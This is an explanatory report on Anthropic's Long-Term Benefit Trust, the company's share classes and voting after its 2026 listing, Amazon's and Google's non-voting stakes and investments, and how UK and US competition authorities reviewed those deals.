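# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its investors Amazon and Google

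## The trust, the two investors and the money

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that develops the Claude models. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), can elect most of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company. They also rent it computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers and sell competing AI models. This combination of roles has drawn the attention of competition authorities. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share.

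Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic and supply much of what it runs on. Whether the trust that picks Anthropic's board can still act independently depends on the kind of power in question. Formal control is the legal power to elect directors, decide stockholder votes or change the governing documents. Competition authorities look for influence over a company's policy, which is weaker than control and which an investor can have with a minority of the votes. Dependence gives leverage to any supplier or funder that the company could not easily replace, even one with no votes. Amazon's and Google's shares carry almost no votes, so the harder questions are about influence and dependence.

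### A company with a public purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of company under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

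PBC status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it gives nobody outside the company a way to make them do so. Anthropic made this point when explaining why it added a trust. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. A PBC board that neglected its public purpose to raise the share price would please the stockholders who could remove it.

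The designers' case for taking some of those elections away from people with money at stake starts from externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction for people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the public cannot bargain over pollution from a factory or the risk that a failing bank poses to the financial system. Anthropic argued that the larger these outside effects are, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves the people who bear them. It expected the effects of AI to be larger than any before, ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole. Laws could in principle address these effects, but Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, report the founders' view that laws and social norms had yet to constrain AI developers as they constrain other powerful technologies.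 The three lawyers drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so theirs is an insiders' account.

The trust gives votes for directors to people who gain nothing when the share price rises. A director who answers to them can delay a profitable model for safety reasons without risking the seat. Anthropic's example was that the trust could ensure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. That boundary is awkward to apply to Amazon and Google, because a cloud contract or a sale of shares stops being ordinary business once it limits what the board can do about safety.

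### The trust and its trustees

The LTBT is a "purpose trust", a form allowed by Delaware law in which the trustees serve a stated purpose rather than particular people, as they would in most trusts. Its purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees exercise their power through a special class of stock, Class T, and receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. They may also request information and resources from Anthropic, which can refuse on some grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information. The public cannot sue to enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

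The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search lasting a year:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil "Buddy" Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
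- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US

Of the earlier trustees, only Shah, who chairs the trust, still serves. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, is now also a trustee. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

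The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the sales document for the IPO. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee. Still, his move exposes a gap in the idea that trustees are financially disinterested, because a trustee who is barred from owning shares in the company can later take a salary from it.

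Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the prospectus has the sitting trustees appoint a new one by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Investors have no role in this procedure. Management learns of a candidate in advance because Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, as reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

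### From one director to a majority

Anthropic began planning the trust during its first large funding round, the Series A in 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the investment documents. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and fix them. At the close of its Series C round, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which it gave to the trust. The same amendment gave investors from that round onward a board seat to fill.

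The board then had five seats, and the trust would gain the power to elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. It would be able to elect a majority within four years in any event. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted the chance to correct mistakes, and because it thought young companies work better with fewer parties involved in governing them.

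The board later grew to seven. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became its fourth appointee later that year, joining Hastings, the software executive Jay Kreps, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors then formed a majority.

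The trust lost that majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026, and it had still not filled the seat on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. For more than four months, the trustees had appointed only three of the six serving directors, although nobody outside the trust had taken away their right to appoint a fourth and regain the majority. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected.

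### The five classes of stock

The listing changed the company's share structure. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of common stock in the S-1, of which the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One per share; together at most 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Full | Public investors, co-founders and others |
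| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

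The "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders at large, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but an unaffiliated buyer of their shares can get them, because Class N stock generally converts to Class A in such a sale.

### What Amazon and Google paid, and what they promised

Headlines about these investments have tended to add cash and conditional promises together. For example, Google's "$40 billion" investment of April 2026 was $10 billion in cash and $30 billion that depended on Anthropic's performance. The table lists the two separately.

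| Date | Investor | Paid | Promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 and 2024 | Amazon | $8 billion | |
| 2023 to early 2026 | Google | More than $3 billion | |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion more, on commercial milestones |
| 24 April 2026 | Google | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion more, on performance targets |
| Late April to mid-November 2026 | Amazon | About $5 billion (inferred) | Up to about $15 billion left (inferred) |
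| Late April to mid-November 2026 | Google | About $10 billion (inferred) | $20 billion left |
| 20 November 2026 | Google | About $10 billion, for Class N shares at $83 | $10 billion left |
| **Total at the listing** | **Amazon** | **About $18 billion** | |
| **Total at the listing** | **Google** | **About $33 billion** | |

Google invested first, putting in $300 million in 2023 for a stake of roughly 10% and later another $2 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon's early money took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares at an agreed price. Amazon can exchange its notes at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year it lent the money, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, the shares were worth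 about forty times what Amazon paid at the lower price and about sixteen times what it paid at the higher one.

Both companies also got good terms in April 2026, when each invested at a valuation of $350 billion, not counting the new money. Other investors had by then offered to invest at more than $800 billion, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) concluded that Amazon had negotiated better terms than they had. The rest of Amazon's commitment, up to $20 billion, depended on what Bloomberg's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026) called "certain commercial milestones". Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Google attached its own conditions to the further $30 billion. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts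 Anthropic later filed allow Google to tie that money to revenue targets.

The inferred rows are calculated from other reported figures. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round in May 2026, including $15 billion that cloud companies had committed earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Fortune (2026) treated Amazon's part as the same $5 billion Amazon had announced in April. On that reading, Amazon would have paid $13 billion by the autumn, but its quarterly report listed $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon must therefore have paid another $5 billion, most likely in Series H and out of the $20 billion it had promised. Similarly, Google's early money and April payment total about $13 billion, but it had paid about $23 billion before the IPO. The $10 billion difference matches the fall in its remaining commitment over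 the same months, from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Google made its last purchase in a $26 billion private sale of Class N shares that Anthropic held alongside the IPO. The purchase brought in new cash but did not add to Google's commitment, because the two companies counted it toward what Google had already promised. Amazon bought nothing in that sale. By then the outstanding promises mattered much less than they had in the spring, because Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and the private sale. Amazon and Google still had perhaps $25 billion to invest if Anthropic met every condition.

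### The two stakes after the listing

The final prospectus gave exact figures for both investors' holdings. *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's at 14.6% (1.94 billion shares, worth about $161 billion at the offer price) and Google's at 13.4% (1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion). Outsiders had not previously had an exact figure for Amazon. In June, Fortune (2026) estimated its holding in the mid-to-high teens, while court documents had put Google's at roughly 14%. Two days before trading began, Technopolis News reported slightly higher projections of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google.

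Even the final percentages are slightly too high, because they leave out 147 million extra shares that the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, had an option to buy. The banks bought all of them, which lowers each stake by about 0.15 percentage points.

Amazon and Google had together paid about $51 billion for shares worth about $308 billion, a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. Amazon has converted only some of its notes into shares. It could convert the rest without a new investment, which would raise its holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company, though a contractual cap restricts when it can do this.

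## Votes, board seats and the power to change the trust

Amazon and Google cannot elect a director or vote on general matters, and they could not before the listing either. Formal control also includes the power to change or remove the trust. Outsiders found it harder to judge whether the two companies could help do that, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until October 2026.

### Before the listing

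Google's terms became public through the US government's lawsuit over Google's search monopoly. In 2025, The New York Times reported that, according to court documents, Google owned about 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

Amazon began as a lender, which gave it no vote, and it took no board seat. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's quarterly report describes the $8 billion of notes it bought between 2023 and 2025 as converting to non-voting preferred stock.

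In 2024, Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel told Time magazine that neither Amazon nor Google held voting shares. He said they therefore could not elect directors, and their shares would not count toward the supermajority (a majority set well above half) needed to rewrite the trust's rules. Israel was speaking for Anthropic, but the court documents later confirmed what he said about Google's votes.

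Anthropic gave Amazon and Google no power over its board, but it was evidently willing to give some to other investors. Until the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, while holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter also required approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board for certain decisions listed in an unpublished agreement.

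The charter also let the chief executive break a tied board vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. While Jay Kreps's seat was empty, Dario Amodei could therefore have broken a tie between the trust's three appointees and the other three directors.

### How each class votes now

The trust still elects four of the seven directors, the general vote elects the other three, and Class N elects none. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the general vote, so it can fill those three seats even if every other stockholder opposes its candidates.

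Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and Founder LLC can thus together choose the entire board. Investors as a group have less power over the board than they had before the listing, because the general vote now fills the seat that holders of voting preferred stock used to control. Anthropic warned Class A buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

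The trust's majority consists of four seats, and Zinner notes that one of them needs an additional approval. If that approval were withheld and the seat stayed empty, the trust would again have three appointees on a board of six.

Class F votes as a block only when a majority of the founders still in Founder LLC agree on a position. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportion as Class A's. If Class A holders divided 60 to 40 on a director, Class F would divide the same way, and the public stockholders' preference would win. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, so at least five would have to leave.

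Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on specified protections, and an employee who joins a competitor loses them. Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by two charities, which increases the founders' voting power whenever those shares count.

The founders' majority does not let them amend the charter alone. Under Delaware law, a company's board must approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. Founder LLC can pass or defeat an amendment in the stockholder vote, but a majority of directors must approve it first, and the trust has the right to elect that majority.

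### The 12% limit on Amazon's notes

At the IPO, some of Amazon's notes converted into about 293 million shares of Class N stock. Notes for another 1.55 billion shares became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if Amazon has room under a 12% ownership limit. Anthropic repays any unconverted notes in cash when they fall due. Even if all the rollover notes converted and raised Amazon's ownership to 23.6%, Amazon could not vote in any director's election, because the new shares would also be Class N.

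The limit appears to conflict with the 14.6% that Amazon already owns, most likely because the two percentages use different share counts. The 14.6% is based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, which excludes options, unvested employee shares and the rollover notes. Cape Fear Advisors added up everything Anthropic could issue under its existing plans and contracts and reached about 18.1 billion shares.

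The numbers support this explanation. Before any notes converted at the IPO, Amazon was due about 1.64 billion shares from its preferred stock, or 12.4% of the shares outstanding. If the limit used that count, Amazon could not have converted any notes. Its final holding of 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which lies between the two counts. The limit therefore probably includes some shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, although the exact formula is unconfirmed.

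The limit does little to protect the trust, because Amazon could apparently waive it. According to the prospectus, Amazon "elected not to waive" it for the IPO. A company that wanted as much of Anthropic as possible would presumably have waived the limit, but Amazon had competition-law reasons to keep its holding small and non-voting.

Google's 2026 purchase agreement has its own ownership limit. If the purchase alongside the IPO had taken Google over that limit, the excess money would have gone into a rollover note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google received the full $10 billion in shares and ended with a 13.4% stake, also below the 15% in the older court documents.

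### Ways the investors' shares could come to matter

**If Amazon sold its shares**, they would generally convert to Class A and carry votes that Amazon itself never had. Subtracting the known Class N holdings from the shares outstanding leaves at most about 8.6 billion Class A shares today. If outsiders bought Amazon's whole stake, they would hold at least 18% of the enlarged Class A, or about 9% of the general vote. Other Class A holders would lose that voting power, since Class F keeps its 50.1% however many shares exist. If the founders were deadlocked, the buyers' weight would roughly double, because Class F would copy the Class A result.

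Amazon could choose who buys its shares, and a large buyer might have similar views. But even with the support of every other Class A holder, that buyer could fill only three of the seven board seats, and only if the founders were divided or gone.

If Class F lapsed, Class A would decide the whole general vote, including the three seats that Founder LLC now controls. The trust would keep its four seats because Class T has no expiry date. Amazon and Google would gain nothing directly, since the end of Class F does not give votes to Class N.

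Amazon and Google probably have a vote in only one case, when a charter amendment would harm their Class N shares. Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives the holders of a class a separate vote on any amendment that would change the powers, preferences or special rights of their shares for the worse, even if the charter makes those shares non-voting. The amendment fails unless a majority of the class approves it.

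Amazon and Google hold about 78% of the Class N shares whose owners are known, even when the count includes the shares that Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund. Together they could block an amendment that, for example, stopped Class N from converting to Class A on a sale. But that veto would be narrow. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court denied holders of non-voting shares a class vote on amendments that shielded company officers from some lawsuits. It held that the statute protects the particular rights a charter attaches to a class of shares, and that stockholders' general right to sue is not one of them. On that reading, an amendment to the trust's Class T powers would not trigger a Class N vote unless it also altered the rights of Class N shares. Without a class vote, the two companies could not block such an amendment, and they could not force one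 either.

Section 367 of the same law lets stockholders sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its three interests, and it does not require their shares to have votes. In a listed company, the plaintiffs need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, about 24,100 shares would have been enough, and Amazon and Google own many thousands of times that number.

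An investor could use such a lawsuit to argue that the board had sacrificed too much profit to safety, or too much safety to profit. Either claim would be hard to win, because Section 365 protects a director whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board that delayed a model after weighing evidence of danger should easily qualify for this protection. A lawsuit could take up the directors' time and money, but winning one would not give an investor the right to choose their replacements.

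Long-standing stockholders may have a second route to court through their right to enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this right depended on how much "equity" they held, which could include non-voting shares. A stockholder suing on this basis would be asking a court to make the trustees follow the existing agreement, not to change its terms.

### Could stockholders make the trust powerless?

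The best-known objection to the trust comes from Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It does not depend on anyone outvoting the trust in a board election. Stein-Perlman's concern was that stockholders might be able to change the rules under which the trust elects directors at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees.
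2. Anthropic had not published the size of that supermajority, so outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to assemble.
3. A few investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might control a large fraction of the shares, and investors who care about profit might reach the threshold easily.
4. If so, the trust would keep its power only for as long as it did not seriously displease them.

Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, confirmed that the override exists and described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees. The designers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees, and they set the required majority to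 rise over time as Anthropic's technology grew more powerful.

Trustees choose their own successors, so without a failsafe nobody could correct a trust that had become incompetent or been captured by an outside interest. But stockholders can also use this override against trustees who are doing their job well. Even if stockholders never use it, trustees might avoid starting disputes they expect to lose.

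If Amazon's and Google's shares do not count toward the supermajority, as Israel replied, owning a quarter of the company does not help them reach it. The older charter supports this. In a follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman quoted the test for amending the charter's provisions on the trust. One route, available until November 2025, required a majority of the founders' voting common stock and a majority of the Series A preferred stock, along with other approvals. Investors bought the Series A stock in 2021, two years before Google or Amazon invested.

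The reply does not rebut the rest of the objection, because founders, employees and the investors who did have votes could still have combined against the trustees. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that called Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Amazon and Google posed a risk through leverage rather than formal control, since they might persuade stockholders who had votes.

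### Who can override the trust now

Shortly before Anthropic filed for its IPO, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions under rules nobody outside had seen. Earlier, loops had searched Anthropic's charter for a way to override the trust and found none. The charter allowed the trust's Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

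Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October 2026 as Exhibit 99.1 to its S-1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as they keep Class F, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left.

If this reading is right, insiders can override the trust. That fits the new share classes, since Class F gives the founders a common vote and Class E gives employees a vote on certain protections. The original objection would then be less about Amazon and Google than about the people the trust exists to check. Founders and employees may care more about Anthropic's mission than outside investors do, but many of them also have a lot of money in its shares.

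The exact majority is unconfirmed. Mowshowitz's summary gives no percentage, and the thresholds in the new agreement can't be assumed to match those in the older charter. Whether Class N shares count toward an override is also unconfirmed. Israel's assurance dates from 2024, although Anthropic still describes Class N as non-voting except where the law requires a vote. Exhibit 99.1 should settle both points.

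The blacked-out passages that Rijo describes in the other exhibits cover commercial terms: chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the computing capacity tied to Amazon's, and several conversion prices. The "Voting Agreement" that loops found mentioned in the old charter may be a more relevant gap. The trust appeared to be a party to it, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement.

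## What competition authorities decided about the deals

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both deals in 2024 and closed its cases without assessing whether the deals harmed competition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of them in 2025 but brought no case. Both authorities acted before the much larger investments of 2026.

### Why a stake without votes can matter

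Owning part of a rival changes an investor's incentives even if the investor cannot vote. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. If a customer switches from Gemini to Claude and $100 of profit moves to Anthropic, Google's 13.4% stake gives it a claim on about $13 of that profit. This gives Google slightly less reason to compete for the customer. An investor may also learn a rival's plans, or influence its decisions by threatening to withhold money or supplies.

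UK merger law can apply to such an investor if it has material influence over the company. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) defines this as the ability to materially influence a company's policy in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The CMA considers shareholdings, board seats, consultation rights, supply contracts and financial dependence together. Its guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company pursued a particular policy. An investor can also have influence without making an explicit demand, because the CMA may consider whether the company would avoid a strategy that it expected to cause a conflict with the investor.

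Material influence alone does not bring a deal under UK merger control. In 2024, the deal also had to meet one of two tests:

- **Turnover:** the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million.
- **Share of supply:** the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and the deal increased that share.

These tests determine only whether the CMA has the power to act. The CMA did not go on to assess whether either Anthropic deal would substantially reduce competition.

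### Amazon: too little UK business

According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, the CMA had already warned about such deals, describing an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving a few large technology companies. The word "clears" in that headline overstates what the CMA then decided about Amazon.

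When the CMA published *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had become Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic had agreed to use Amazon's AI chips and to offer future models on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. Amazon could also use Claude in its own products. None of these arrangements was exclusive.

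Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA redacted another right from its full decision but described it in its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Amazon would be the first to hear of any potential change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer within a set period. This right did not allow Amazon to force a sale. It is unconfirmed whether the right still applied after the listing.

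The CMA considered that computing, distribution and consultation arrangements like those between Amazon and Anthropic could contribute to material influence. Amazon denied having such influence. The CMA did not decide whether it did, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies' combined share of supply reached 25%. It closed the case on 27 September 2024, and its published decision does not mention the trust.

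The CMA has therefore never decided whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic. This is a large gap because Amazon was the bigger investor at the time and Anthropic's main cloud provider.

### Google: no material influence

The CMA did decide the question for Google. It first learned of Google's special rights on 18 April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. These rights were in a side letter, a separate agreement that adds to the main investment contracts. Google and Anthropic signed the first version in October 2022 and the latest in August 2024. The letter let Google, like Amazon, consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA blacked out two further rights.

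The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). It invited comments on 30 July 2024, opened its formal inquiry on 24 October and closed it on 19 November.

Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and the CMA noted that their interests might differ from Google's. Technical expertise could have given Google's advice extra weight, but the same was true of Amazon's advice. Anthropic bought computing power from both companies, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. None of Anthropic's computing, distribution or funding agreements required it to get Google's consent for a course of action.

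The CMA based its finding on a large volume of the companies' internal documents as well as the contracts. The documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it concerned technical work. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting commercial policy. If no serious dispute had arisen by then, the documents are weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave in one.

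The law firm Weil emphasised the weight the CMA gave to the non-exclusive contracts. That reasoning depends heavily on Amazon, which was both the alternative supplier and an investor whose interests might counter Google's. But both companies profit when Anthropic buys more computing power and sells more access to Claude, and a long delay to a new model could reduce revenue for both. The CMA reviewed each partnership separately and did not ask what influence the two investors might have if they wanted the same thing.

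Google's deal also failed the turnover test. The CMA did not decide whether the deal met the share-of-supply test, although it noted that Google and Anthropic offered two of the leading AI models.

The trust appears briefly in this decision. A footnote describes its purpose and its power to elect directors, and the main text records Anthropic's statement that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google. The CMA was checking whether Google might be able to influence Anthropic through the trustees. The published text does not address whether the trust could protect Anthropic from an investor's pressure.

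### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied agreements, internal documents and competition analyses until September.

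The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is not a legal ruling. It states that staff did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally or carry out a formal economic analysis. It also omits confidential details, so readers often cannot tell whether a term belonged to one of Anthropic's deals or to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired large equity stakes and rights to share revenue. At least one partnership gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Some companies treated a full takeover of the AI developer as a possibility in their internal documents, although others were less receptive.

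The deals also required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the FTC called "circular spending". According to press reports collected by FTC staff, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. One cloud company reasoned internally that the arrangement limited its losses, because it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

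In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. A clause like this could matter to a board that wanted a cautious, limited release. But it does not require the developer to release a model at all, so a board could withhold a dangerous model from every customer without breaking it.

The staff named three risks to watch. The partnerships might make it harder for other AI developers to obtain computing power and skilled workers. They might also make it harder for developers such as Anthropic to change cloud provider, because of spending commitments and software written for one company's chips. Finally, the investors could see technical and financial information that might help them build competing products. One investor acknowledged that its partner felt a "competitive threat" from it.

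FTC chair Lina Khan said the report showed how such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key resources. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) stressed AI's promise for innovation and economic growth. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair within days, and the FTC has not since announced a case against the Amazon or Google partnership.

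### The attempt to make Google sell

The US Justice Department came closer than either authority to undoing one of the deals. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November, the department proposed that the court make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included its stake in Anthropic.

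Anthropic objected, telling the court that a forced sale would lower its value, make it harder to raise money and help its larger rivals. Three months earlier, after the UK decision, the East Anglian Daily Times had quoted Anthropic describing itself as "an independent company". The two positions are compatible, since the forced sale of a stake of about 14% could hurt a company even if the seller does not control it. Still, the objection is evidence that Google's money mattered to Anthropic.

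In March 2025, the Justice Department dropped the demand. It had concluded that barring Google from AI investments could have unintended consequences, and asked instead that Google give advance notice of future ones. Mehta's final judgment in September 2025 did not require Google to sell its Anthropic stake, and Google has since invested far more in the company.

### Why the investors may prefer not to have votes

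US merger rules give Amazon and Google their own reasons to avoid voting rights. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions and wait while officials review them. In 2026, the lowest threshold for notification is a little over $130 million. The main test for share purchases applies to "voting securities", defined as securities that entitle their holder to vote for directors, now or after conversion.

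| What the investor acquires | Notification before purchase |
| --- | --- |
| Voting shares above the threshold | Required, unless an exemption applies |
| Non-voting shares that give the investor no future vote for directors | Not required, whatever the price |
| Notes or shares convertible into voting shares | Not required at purchase, but may be required before conversion |

Rule 802.31 exempts the purchase of convertible voting securities, and Rule 801.32 treats their later conversion as a new acquisition. Amazon's remaining notes convert into non-voting Class N shares, so converting them should not require a filing. An outsider who bought a large block of Amazon's shares would receive voting Class A stock and might have to file.

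Another exemption covers purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting securities "solely for the purpose of investment". Amazon and Google would struggle to use it because they compete with Anthropic, and US officials regard competing with a company as inconsistent with a purely passive purpose.

Amazon and Google also have a reason to avoid board seats under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which generally prohibits the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies. According to the FTC, Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat at OpenAI in 2024 while regulators were examining the companies' partnership.

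Many large technology deals are not reported to antitrust agencies. FTC staff cited an earlier study that counted 616 unreported acquisitions by five technology companies, including Amazon and Google, and found that 94 of them exceeded the size threshold for notification. A deal that is exempt from notification can still be illegal, and the agencies can challenge it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially.

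Amazon and Google would therefore have had good reasons to accept non-voting shares even if Anthropic had never created a trust. Their lack of votes still protects the trust, but it is weak evidence that either company gave up votes for that purpose.

### What has changed since 2024

Several facts behind the UK decisions are now out of date.

| | At the 2024 decisions | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
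| Amazon's investment | $4 billion | About $18 billion |
| Google's investment | About $2.5 billion, according to press reports | About $33 billion |
| Anthropic's UK turnover | Below £70 million | Almost certainly above £100 million (inferred) |
| UK turnover threshold | £70 million | £100 million |

The turnover estimate is based on Anthropic's growth. Lichtenberg reports that the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies for selling Claude rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Worldwide sales large enough to produce such fees would put Anthropic's British turnover above £100 million even if only a small fraction of those sales were in Britain.

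A UK reform that took effect in January 2025 also lets the CMA review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has a sufficient connection to the UK. Google should easily meet the share and turnover thresholds because of its dominance in search.

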